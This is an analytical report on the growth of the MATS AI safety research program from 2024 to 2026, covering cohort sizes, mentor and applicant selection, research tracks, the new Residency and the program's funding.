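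In the July 2026 advertisement, MATS wrote that recent extensions had 70 to 80 people, chosen from the strongest scholars in the main program. By August, however, MATS was accepting more than 80% of extension applicants, so most of the selection happens when people first apply to MATS or when scholars decide whether to seek an extension.

MATS also wrote in the advertisement, without giving figures, that scholars typically leave the extension with at least one publication at a major machine learning conference and their next career step arranged. This would be a clear improvement on the 2024 results, and it is plausible because the extra months give scholars more time to finish a paper and get it through review. But MATS was trying to recruit staff, and its claim is weaker evidence than a survey with a stated number of replies.

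### MATS's own London office

MATS had its own office in London by April 2026 and may have opened it in autumn 2025. *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)*, a MATS job advertisement from that autumn, refers to "our office in Old Street". This could still have meant space at LISA, which is in the same neighborhood. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* gives LISA's address as 25 Holywell Row.

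The earliest clear evidence of a separate office is MATS's *Community Manager (London)* (2026), an April 2026 advertisement for a job in Central Street. MATS rents the space from Fora, a co-working company, according to MATS's *Office Manager (London)* (2026). LISA still runs its shared office for other programs and organizations. LASR Labs, another AI safety research program, told applicants in August 2026 that they would work in LISA's office.

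MATS's London staff has grown along with the extension. Its team page now lists at least eight research managers in London, up from the equivalent of two in spring 2024. The team also has its own operations and community staff, and a manager for the extension. In July 2026, MATS was hiring two more program managers to run the extension.

The office has also made London a site for the main program. In 2025 scholars went to Berkeley by default, and MATS used London mainly for those whose mentors preferred it or who could not get a US visa in time. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for applicants, describes a similar arrangement for that summer. MATS names both Berkeley and London as its main locations for the cohort starting in January 2027, although most scholars have historically chosen Berkeley.

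London is no longer the default location for extensions. Scholars can now choose between Berkeley, London and Washington, or work remotely if their mentor agrees. Visas are also less of a reason to leave California, because MATS now supports foreign scholars' applications for J-1 visas, which the United States issues to exchange visitors. MATS offers no visa support to scholars who want to spend the main program in London.

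## Summer 2024 to summer 2025: larger cohorts and a new way to choose mentors

The extension grew partly because the main program did. After two cohorts of about 60 scholars each, MATS had about 90 in summer 2024, working with 40 mentors. Around the same time it incorporated as a nonprofit.

The next cohort, in winter 2024–25, was smaller. MATS planned for 80 scholars and accepted 77. In a March 2025 call for applications, MATS (2025) put its last two cohorts at about 80 to 90 scholars, which matches the separate figures if 77 is rounded to 80. Growth resumed in summer 2025, when MATS had 98 scholars and 57 mentors.

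| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 6.0, summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| 7.0, winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |

Between the first and last of these cohorts, the number of scholars rose by 56% while the number of mentors more than doubled. There were therefore fewer scholars per mentor, but not every scholar necessarily got more of a mentor's attention, because some mentors supervised the same scholars together. When MATS counted each such pair as one mentor, the median scholar in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with two other scholars, up from one the summer before.

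### Nearly three times as many applicants

In spring 2024, Kidd told MATS donors on Manifund that 1,220 people had applied for the summer cohort, up from 429 for the previous one. A change in the application may explain some of the increase. In summer 2023, applicants had to answer mentors' questions from the start, which must have put some people off. For summer 2024, applicants first filled out a general form, and only those who passed that stage chose mentors and answered their questions.

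Kidd expected to accept 3% to 5% of the 1,220 applicants, or 37 to 61 people, but the final cohort was about 90, or 7%. Extra funding probably explains the difference, because he was still raising money at the time and later reported that the summer program needed no more money.

One applicant described the process in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. The first form was quick. Weeks later, MATS sent the mentors' questions in three batches, the first covering 18 mentors. The applicant answered questions for 13 mentors and received 12 interview invitations and five offers, an unusual result, but took another opportunity. The applicant spent 31 hours on the whole process.

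Written answers mattered less than the applicant had expected. Only three of the 13 mentors offered an interview, and another made an offer without receiving any answers. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the most common subject was ideas for research the mentor was planning. Experience in the mentor's own area seemed to count for more than other experience. Each mentor then sent MATS a ranked list, and MATS made offers from the top until the mentor's places were full. Some mentors had very few places. For example, a mentor might write in an invitation that they were interviewing nine of 200 candidates and could accept one. The overall odds of getting into MATS were better because people could apply to many mentors.

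For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. If both figures refer to the 98 scholars who took part, about 2,300 people started an application and 1,400 finished one. The 7% is probably more comparable to the 15% acceptance rate for winter 2023–24.

### 87 people offer to mentor

More people also wanted to be mentors. In January 2025, MATS published an account of how it had chosen that winter's mentors from 87 applicants. Each applicant had said how many scholars they expected to accept on average, and the answers added up to 223, almost three times the 80 scholars MATS had planned for. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 took part.

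MATS's executives had reviewed mentors themselves in 2023, drawing on the opinions of experts they trusted. They now made that advice a formal part of the process because the staff were not experts in every branch of AI safety. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of large AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

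Most of the 12 worked in several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, and five on evaluations or demonstrations of misaligned behavior. Five worked on governance, national security or information security, and three on scalable oversight. Another three covered cooperative AI, value alignment and agent foundations, with only one working on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what it is to be an agent).

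Prospective mentors described their field, their research and supervision experience, and the projects they might supervise. Advisers mostly reviewed people in areas they knew. They could give each one:

- an overall rating from 1 to 10, and how confident they were in it
- the minimum and the ideal number of scholars for that mentor
- any conflict of interest
- written comments

The median applicant had four reviewers. Everyone had at least three except one late applicant, who had a single reviewer.

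MATS then averaged the ratings, taking confidence and conflicts of interest into account. It generally accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some people between 5 and 7 to diversify the research, partly because it suspected that its sample of advisers was biased. It paid special attention to advisers who specialized in neglected areas when considering people in those areas. An agent foundations researcher with an average of 6 could therefore be accepted over an interpretability researcher with 6.5.

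MATS used the advisers' ratings and recommendations to decide how many scholars each mentor would get. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from their former scholars and from research managers. MATS set the cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to arrive at about 80 scholars.

Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them, so it offered more scholars to other mentors and accepted additional mentors from a waiting list. It also made room for one latecomer because that person was very prominent in the field. Even so, it added fewer mentors and scholars than it had hoped and finished three scholars short of its target.

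MATS called this system a "chain of trust", in which it selects advisers, who select mentors, who select scholars, who often select their own projects. This slightly overstates the advisers' power, because MATS's staff chose among mentor applicants with averages between 5 and 7 and decided which areas counted as neglected. The advisers did largely settle the outcome for applicants with averages of 7 or more. MATS said it would use almost the same process for summer 2025.

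### What was still scarce

Willing mentors were clearly no longer scarce. In 2022 the organizers had called mentor time their limiting constraint, and one reader of the 2025 account was amazed that 87 people had applied because he or she had assumed senior researchers were too busy. But offering to mentor takes little effort, and 223 was only the number of scholars that applicants expected to take if MATS chose them.

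Highly rated mentors were in shorter supply. If MATS followed its rule of thumb, it accepted everyone rated 7 or higher and still had places for lower-rated mentors. It could have given those places to the top mentors, but some of them did not want all the scholars they had already been offered. So Kidd could still reasonably call mentorship the field's bottleneck, even though MATS turned away more than half of the people who volunteered to mentor.

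In September 2024, MATS told applicants that it had enough funding for its planned winter cohort but was collecting donations for the following summer. In an appeal late that year, Kidd wrote that MATS would gladly add interested mentors and scholars in summer 2025, at a cost of $35,000 per scholar. By then, 48 people had expressed interest in mentoring that summer, and places for at least some of them depended on whether MATS could raise the money.

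### The argument over unnamed advisers

In its January 2025 account, MATS said it was describing its process so that funders and collaborators could trust it. But it gave only totals of advisers by field and type of organization, not their names. A commenter objected that these totals gave outsiders almost no useful information, because knowing that some advisers worked at large AI companies or were interested in control didn't help anyone judge whether their opinions were any good. The commenter thought MATS should be more specific about its criteria or, better still, publish the names so that particular people would be accountable.

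MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisers without their consent. It compared the system to anonymous peer review at a journal, where reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals and the editors are responsible for the result. MATS's staff and its main funders had the editors' role. MATS conceded that a list of names without the ratings might be enough to earn public trust, and said it would discuss this with the advisers.

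The commenter accepted that there was a trade-off but disliked the comparison, arguing that anonymous peer review is fairly recent and has not worked especially well. For most of the history of science, the commenter said, editors relied on referees whose names were known. The commenter suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of MATS's funders, had done with its grant recommenders. Only a minority had agreed to be named, but even a few names were useful.

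MATS later did almost exactly this. It named ten of the 12 advisers, and the other two asked to stay anonymous. The ten included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. All ten also advised on the summer 2025 cohort, for which MATS named five more advisers.

The list resolves most of the objection, because outsiders can now look up what nearly all the advisers have written and decide how far to trust their judgment. Advisers can also be honest in their reviews, since nobody can tell who gave which rating. But outsiders still can't see how many advisers reviewed a given mentor or whether MATS followed their advice.

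The names also show that at least five of the ten advisers, including the four above, were mentors themselves in summer 2025. MATS wrote that it ignored advisers' ratings of themselves and required them to declare other conflicts of interest. But an adviser who is also a mentor competes with other mentor applicants for a limited number of places, and may favor people who share their view of what matters. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge mentors are often mentors too. Including advisers who do not supervise MATS scholars reduces the problem, and at least some of the ten appear not to supervise any.

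### Less interpretability, more oversight and control

The advisers' ratings also helped determine what the cohort would study. MATS had said in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that it planned to take fewer interpretability scholars.

The summer 2024 cohort still did a great deal of interpretability research. Seven of the 24 mentors MATS had announced by that spring worked on interpretability, as many as on oversight and control. At least eight papers that MATS associates with the cohort involve sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

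The following winter, MATS sorted its mentors into five tracks. The agency track covered how to model AI agents, how they interact and how some can be aligned with others.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
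| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

The applicants in MATS's breakdown add up to 86, one short of its total. Interpretability had the most applicants and by far the lowest acceptance rate, even though half of the advisers worked in the field. MATS did not publish ratings by track, so the reason is unclear. Advisers may have given interpretability researchers lower ratings, or MATS may have passed over those rated between 5 and 7 because it already had enough people in the field.

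Interpretability mentors who got in received more scholars than most, an average of 2.6 each, compared with 1.3 for governance mentors. Interpretability therefore made up 18% of mentors but 23% of scholars.

For summer 2025, the best evidence is the list of 71 research posters that MATS (2025) published after the program. It names 88 people, so about ten of the 98 scholars are missing. Sorting those people by the track of their poster gives a rough comparison with earlier cohorts:

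| Research area | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2024–25 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 23% | 18% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 31% | 34% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Agency | no separate figure | 13% | 10% |
| Governance | no separate figure | 10% | 9% |
| Security | no separate figure | no separate track | 9% |

The three columns come from different methods. Kidd classified scholars' research for the first, and MATS used the mentor's track for the second. The tracks are also loose categories. One summer 2025 project in the evaluations track examined how a model represents itself internally, which could easily have counted as interpretability.

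But labels alone can't explain a change this large. Interpretability fell from about 28 scholars in winter 2023–24 to 18 a year later and 16 people on the summer 2025 posters, while the program grew by more than half. Half of those 16 worked with Nanda. Oversight and control grew from about 11 scholars to at least 30. Both changes matched MATS's stated plans. MATS had also planned to expand evaluations, where the number of scholars rose but their share of the program hardly changed.

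### Governance and security

MATS had earlier struggled to find governance mentors, but it had at least four in summer 2024 and six the following winter. Governance remained a small area, with eight scholars that winter.

MATS broadened its recruitment for summer 2025. It had described its field as AI alignment in its call for the previous winter, but now named alignment, security and governance. Its list of mentors' employers now also included GovAI (a research center on AI governance), RAND (a think tank) and the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group). Applicants could now qualify with experience in government or forecasting as well as in technical research.

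Security became a track of its own that summer. It concerned keeping valuable models under their developers' control and making sure that AI improves cybersecurity instead of weakening it. The cohort appears to have had six tracks, although MATS later wrote that it had worked within an "established five-track structure". MATS's list of posters has six tracks, and in July 2025 MATS described six for the summer on its applications page.

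Several of the security projects addressed the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need in order to copy it. Roy Rinberg worked on detecting attempts to smuggle weights out in a model's ordinary output, and on compressing that output so that a limit on outgoing data would better prevent theft. Yoav Tzfati developed standards that would let AI companies quickly adopt protections strong enough to stop a hostile state.

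In governance, three scholars worked with the forecaster Eli Lifland. Two wrote alternative branches of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and the third modeled how long countries could be confident that a treaty to pause AI development would last. Others studied lessons from financial regulation after 2008 and ways AI companies might conceal their systems' risks.

The governance and security tracks overlapped. Mauricio Baker supervised a governance project on verifying what a data center is computing without revealing private information, and a security project on how a company could prove claims about its use of computing power. Each track had eight people on the posters, so together they were as large as interpretability.

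## 2026: 120 scholars, an autumn cohort and multi-year residencies

In its call for summer 2025, MATS described itself as a twice-yearly program. For 2026 it planned three cohorts: one in winter, one from June to August, and its first autumn cohort, from September 28 to December 4. When MATS opened applications for the autumn cohort, it said it was moving to three fellowships a year to expand capacity for research and training.

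MATS announced that the summer cohort would be its largest yet, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors. It did not give these figures when it advertised the winter and autumn cohorts. The autumn program lasted 10 weeks, compared with 12 for the summer program. It ended less than seven weeks before the next cohort starts on January 19, 2027.

A third cohort each year also makes the extension larger. If 75 scholars from each cohort stay for six months, about 112 people are in the extension at any time, compared with 75 with two cohorts a year. This may be one reason MATS was hiring more extension staff in July 2026.

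### From review by each stream to central review

Each MATS stream used to review its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS scored the applications itself and passed only some on to the streams.

Most of the public information about this process comes from a set of 31 short analyses dated May 10, 2026. They have no named author and are not on MATS's website, but MATS (2026) almost certainly produced them. They use anonymized records of individual applicants and mentors' evaluations of scholars, and include recommendations for choosing the autumn cohort. They also mention saving a data problem "to project memory", which suggests that an AI coding assistant did some of the work.

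The table in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* is more reliable than the commentary, which describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree and a shrinking share with doctorates. In the table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% in winter 2026, while the doctoral share rises from 20% to 28%. The doctoral share then drops to 8% in summer 2026, but the figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, so some data is probably missing.

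MATS used some central review for its winter 2026 cohort. Its *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* uses central-review scores from that cohort, and the author elsewhere described that winter's process as partly centralized. The author's description of summer 2026 as the first cohort with central review is therefore only partly true.

The summer application process had three stages. Applicants first described their background and chose one or more of five tracks. A large language model then removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

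In the second stage, LLMs scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, MATS combined the results in a formula:

- Total score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also adjusted the research score for relevance. Research close to the applicant's chosen streams counted in full, research in a neighboring area counted for 85%, and research in a distant one for 60%. An applicant with an excellent record in a distant field could therefore lose up to a fifth of the maximum total score. That is a substantial penalty in a program that says it looks for people whom other routes into the field might miss.

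In the third stage, applicants chose streams, which tested or interviewed some of them and ranked those they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number left after each step:

| Step | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
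| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 applicants the streams had ranked went on a waiting list. Mentors still decided whom they wanted, but the first two stages had already removed 64% of applicants. Neel Nanda kept his own selection process.

MATS counted 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, before removing seven duplicates. These figures may overstate the growth in applicants, because the 2026 figure includes everyone who completed the first stage and the 2025 figure may include only those who finished every stage. If so, interest in the program hardly changed between the two summers, since about 2,300 people had started an application for summer 2025.

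### How well the scores worked

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* examined whether the empirical track's score predicted which applicants the streams would rank. The chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one was 0.82 among everyone who applied to the track and 0.68 among those who reached the streams. A useless score would get 0.50 and a perfect one 1.00.

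The lower figure is the fairer test because streams never reviewed most of the low-scoring applicants, who therefore had almost no chance of being ranked, whatever their ability. The author recognized that this accounted for most of the higher figure but still cited that figure as evidence for the first of the analysis's "most robust" findings.

A score of 0.68 means that the LLMs identified part of what mentors were looking for. No single formula could have captured all of it, because mentors' priorities differed by stream. For example, interpretability mentors favored mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors favored software engineering and soft skills.

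MATS let some people through to the streams despite low scores, which gives a rough idea of whom the formula missed. Streams ranked five of the 14 people who advanced because of their results on CodeSignal, the programming test MATS introduced in winter 2023–24. They ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. They also ranked eight of the 14 people who had failed the second stage but had taken part in Nanda's training, mostly through his own process. Of the 118 other people MATS added to the streams' pools, streams ranked 11%.

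These results complicate one of the author's main recommendations, which is to reject anyone scoring in roughly the bottom third of those who now reach the streams. That would save mentors a lot of reading, and the author found that streams almost never ranked people with the very lowest scores. But 11% of 118 is 13 people, a meaningful number when only 189 were ranked. MATS would probably need to make some exceptions.

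The author also recommended giving CodeSignal less weight or dropping it. In three cohorts, MATS found that scores on the test predicted who would be admitted but had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings of those admitted.

This is weaker evidence against the test than it looks. A mentor who admits someone with a low score has usually seen another strength in that person, so low-scoring scholars may do as well as the rest even if programming ability matters. The comparison also leaves out everyone mentors rejected for poor programming. To find out whether the test is useful, MATS would have to admit some people without regard to their scores.

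The same problem affects a comparison of the central score with results on a take-home test designed by Anthropic. Among 87 applicants, the correlation was only 0.05, but most of them had already scored well enough to reach the streams, so their central scores varied little.

Nobody could yet compare the score with the summer scholars' later work because the program had not started. For the three preceding cohorts, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The author summarized this as "at most ~25%", another mismatch, since one cohort reached 34%. Evidently, either applications do not show most of what makes a scholar impress a mentor, or MATS has not found a way to measure it.

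Mentors' average ratings of scholars stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The author concluded that changing the selection process alone was unlikely to make cohorts much better. This is reasonable, but the ratings are a crude measure. Mentors who rated a scholar highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on everything else, and different mentors took part each time. The steady ratings are therefore not enough to show that larger cohorts were as strong as smaller ones.

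Central review did not noticeably change the results for men and women. In MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met mentors' standards in summer 2026, a difference that could be due to chance. Women made up 31% of the applicants who gave their gender, up from 24% in winter 2024–25. About four in ten applicants are missing from the summer 2026 comparison.

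Applicants also did worse when Pangram, a detection tool, classified more of their writing as AI-generated. The author thought a clearer policy would be fairer. MATS, which uses LLMs to grade applications, now bars applicants from using them to write any part of an application unless a form or test allows it, and may disqualify those who do.

### Seven tracks

In summer 2026, MATS had five tracks: empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. By autumn it had seven, having added one track for biosecurity and another for founding and field-building. It also appears to have reorganized the policy, governance and infrastructure tracks into three others.

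MATS has published a list of streams for the cohort starting in January 2027. A stream can belong to several tracks, so the 74 entries in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* represent 56 different streams:

| Track | What scholars work on | Streams listed |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Experiments on AI models, including control, interpretability and evaluations | 34 |
| Policy and governance | How governments and institutions should govern advanced AI, and how to enforce the rules | 11 |
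| Biosecurity | Catastrophic biological risks in a world with advanced AI | 9 |
| Theory | The mathematics and philosophy of agency and alignment | 6 |
| Founding and field-building | Starting new organizations and programs | 6 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI development is likely to proceed | 4 |
| Systems security | Protecting the hardware and software that run AI | 4 |

The empirical track includes 61% of the streams. In summer 2026, 76% of applicants chose it, usually along with other tracks, and they received 107 of the 126 offers. Even the specialized tracks are largely experimental, since seven of the nine biosecurity streams and four of the six theory streams also appear under empirical research.

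Such lists are useful because they show what senior researchers want newcomers to work on. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected projects and streams from MATS and three similar programs (SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labeled them by theme. Garg had been applying for research jobs and came to see each project as a bet on where the field needs people. But a list of streams doesn't show how many people each stream takes, which varies widely.

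MATS's new tracks also make it harder to follow the earlier move away from interpretability, because interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control used to be separate tracks and now all fall under empirical research. The term "interpretability" has also become looser. Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, told applicants for summer 2026 that he would use whatever method suited the problem. This could mean examining a model's internal workings or reading the reasoning it writes out before answering.

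The largest streams no longer follow the original model of one mentor with a few scholars. In the "megastream", which MATS offered in summer 2026, mentors from several organizations shared an application and often supervised projects together. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects at the start of the program. Scholars had about a week to try some out before listing their preferences. In the second week they joined a project, usually under the person who had proposed it. By autumn, MATS was calling the megastream the Anthropic stream.

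Other streams place scholars inside an organization. Scholars at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, work in its Berkeley office. They typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

Biosecurity is the MATS research area furthest from the program's origins in alignment theory. For autumn 2026, one stream offered research on physical defenses against engineered pathogens, including which protective equipment to stockpile and how to improvise more. Another offered mathematical modeling to identify which measures against pandemics would be most cost-effective if AI made biological attacks easier. A third covered early detection of biological threats and building safeguards into AI tools for biology. Its mentor told applicants that he or she would give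 strategic advice but not help debug code.

The founding and field-building track is for people who want to start or manage organizations. In its description of the track, MATS argued that the field had more promising ideas than people able to lead work on them, and that money was becoming available faster than organizations could use it. In 2023, by contrast, both MATS and new organizations were short of money.

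Scholars in this track spend ten weeks starting something, with regular advice from founders, executives or investors. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, for example, expects them to spend a week or two deciding what to do and the remaining weeks doing it. At Halcyon, an investor in AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, they can try to build a product or match people in its database with companies that need staff. At Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, they can organize events.

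If the track succeeds, it could also help MATS's research scholars, because new organizations create jobs as well as research. Founders have to raise money and hire people after the program ends, so judging the results will take at least a year or two.

### The MATS Residency

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a second program, the Residency, for researchers who already have a substantial body of work and want to follow their own research agenda. The existing program, which offers three months under a mentor on a stipend, does not suit many established researchers.

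Residents stay for 6 to 24 months and earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year. It has offices for them in London, Berkeley and Washington, where they need to spend only a third of their time. Salaries for 30 residents would total between $4.7 million and $8.6 million a year, excluding benefits and computing.

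MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the three tracks in more detail. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety, such as a machine learning professor on sabbatical or an expert in cybersecurity or liability law. It lasts 6 to 24 months and includes help finding a job. People new to research are not eligible.

Anchor is a staff research job lasting one to two years. MATS designed it for independent researchers who already know the field but don't want to do a PhD, join a company or become a manager. After 12 months, residents get a longer review to guide their second year.

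Incubation, which also lasts 6 to 24 months, is for people starting a new line of research, and often an organization to pursue it. They can apply as a team. Those admitted must submit a 90-day plan that states what would make them stop or change direction, and a plan for handling research that others could misuse.

Residents in all three tracks normally have a progress review every 12 weeks. No mentor directs their work, but they can consult outside advisers when they want to. MATS can therefore run the Residency with much less of senior researchers' time, which it has always considered scarce. The advisers do, however, come from many of the same organizations as its mentors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

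The Residency could also help some former scholars. One group MATS had in mind for Bridge was alumni who temporarily could not join a frontier lab. The Residency's salary, for up to two years, is far more secure than the short grants that often fund independent research. But former scholars will compete with professors and industry researchers for 30 places a year, so the Residency can take only a small fraction of them.

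MATS says the program is not the best choice for everyone. It suggests that people who mainly need money or computing power apply for a grant, and that those without a record in AI safety consider a fellowship as well as Bridge. The case for the Residency is strongest for someone with valuable expertise whose family or career makes a three-month move impractical.

The first residents are due to start in early 2027, so the residency has no results yet. Applications closed on October 31, and MATS planned to make final offers in late December.

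### The size of each cohort

The table below covers every cohort from winter 2023–24 to autumn 2026. The two estimates are based on increases in the total number of participants MATS reports.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 | Actual |
| 6.0, summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 | Actual, rounded |
| 7.0, winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | Actual |
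| 8.0, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | Actual |
| 9.0, winter 2026 | about 81 | no figure | no figure | Estimate |
| 10.0, summer 2026 | 120 (estimate of actual number: 104) | 100 | 1.2 | Planned |
| 11.0, autumn 2026 | no figure | no figure | no figure | MATS announced no size |

The first ratio would be about 3.2 with MATS's lower count of 20 mentors. Either way, the number of scholars per mentor has fallen by more than half. Shared supervision again explains part of the fall, because many of the 100 mentors worked together in streams such as the megastream. In summer 2026, MATS still told scholars to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor.

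MATS's running totals are harder to reconcile with these figures. In November 2024, MATS said it had supported 344 scholars, but the first six cohorts add up to only about 305. Just over a year later, when applications for summer 2026 were open, MATS put the total at 446, while the first eight cohorts add up to about 480. MATS's total rose by 102 during a period in which 175 people took part.

The simplest explanation is that the 344 already included the 77 scholars due to start in January 2025. Both totals would then be 30 to 40 lower than the sum of the cohorts, which makes sense if MATS counts each person only once. Some people took part twice, including Thomas Larsen, who was in the summer 2022 and winter 2022–23 cohorts, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. But MATS wrote that it "has supported" 344 scholars, which should not include people who had yet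 to start.

Alternatively, MATS may have counted people who did only the training phase in 2024 but not later. There were nine such people in summer 2023 and 20 in Nanda's course the following winter. Including them would account for most of the difference in 2024 but not for the low total a year later.

MATS reported 527 alumni while autumn applications were open, before the summer cohort began, and 631 in August. The increase to 527 probably represents the winter 2026 cohort, with 81 new people, and the increase to 631 probably represents the summer cohort, with 104. The cohorts could be slightly larger if some scholars had taken part before.

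An intake of 104 would be 16 short of the plan, but it is plausible because MATS made 126 offers and some people presumably declined. It would make the summer 2026 cohort only 6% larger than the summer 2025 cohort, instead of 22%. On these estimates, the winter and summer cohorts of 2026 had about 185 scholars in total, compared with 175 in 2025, so most of the year's growth must have come from adding the autumn cohort.

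## Who paid for the growth, 2024 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for most of MATS's growth. Its share of the donations MATS received rose from about 65% in 2024 to 96% in 2025, while the total more than tripled to $20.9 million. The program's cost rose less than donations did, because other organizations paid the scholars' stipends and many of the extensions in 2024, and MATS probably took over both costs in 2025.

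### Three ways to pay for one scholar

When its winter 2023–24 cohort began, MATS had no charitable status of its own, so an established charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), received and managed money for it as its fiscal sponsor. Donations to BERI paid for the program, including scholars' housing, office, travel and computing costs, but AI Safety Support paid the scholars' stipends, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

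Open Philanthropy funded BERI to run the program and AI Safety Support to pay stipends. Of the $3.37 million it recommended in November 2023, 78% was for BERI and 22% was for AI Safety Support.

Scholars who stayed for the extension generally needed a third source of funding, a grant in their own name. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Aengus Lynch about $52,000, or $8,700 a month, for a six-month extension, according to Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension*. One of his projects was on latent adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by disturbing its internal activity during training. The grant does not appear in MATS's accounts.

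Open Philanthropy also paid for some extensions in bulk. In October 2024 it granted AI Safety Support $709,567 for up to ten mentors and scholars, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That is at least about $71,000 per person. This money was also outside MATS's own budget.

### Becoming an independent charity

MATS Research was formed in 2023, according to its tax return, and for that year it filed only the short notice that the IRS accepts from very small charities. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists its first donation as $1,000 from BERI on January 29, 2024. This was probably a test of the bank transfer, because $499,000 followed four days later. BERI sent another $1 million in May and June. Open Philanthropy's first payment to the new charity, $3 million, arrived on June 11, shortly before the summer cohort began.

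MATS Research is a 501(c)(3) public charity, so US donors can deduct their gifts. In 2024 its three voting board members, Joshua Jacobson, Michael Aird and Abigail Olvera, were all independent of its management. Kidd and Smith ran it as co-executive directors. MATS has since added a British company, MATS Research UK Ltd, which the charity controls as its only member.

For a time after MATS became independent, some of the program's funding still went to AI Safety Support. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). Stipends therefore probably stayed out of MATS's own accounts for at least another year.

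### The main grants

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | Program |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to ten people |
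| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research costs, winter 2024–25 |
| Listed under 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research costs, winter 2024–25 (may include the $660,000) |
| May 2025 | MATS Research | $23,648,000 | Two years of support |

The June 2024 entry, from Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, covers two grants. The total exactly matches MATS's list of donations, which shows $3,000,000 received in June and $382,029 in November.

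Funding for research costs is harder to trace. Good Ventures lists one grant of $660,000 in December 2024, titled *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*, and MATS received that amount on December 30. Open Philanthropy lists two grants totaling $2,321,550 under the same title with "(2025)" added, for research by the same cohort.

If the $660,000 grant was one of that pair, the other was $1,661,550. The nearly identical descriptions suggest that it was, but the added year suggests a separate, later award. None of MATS's payments equals $1,661,550 or $2,321,550, so they don't show which is right. Open Philanthropy gave either $2.3 million or $3.0 million for the research costs of 77 scholars, about $30,000 or $39,000 each.

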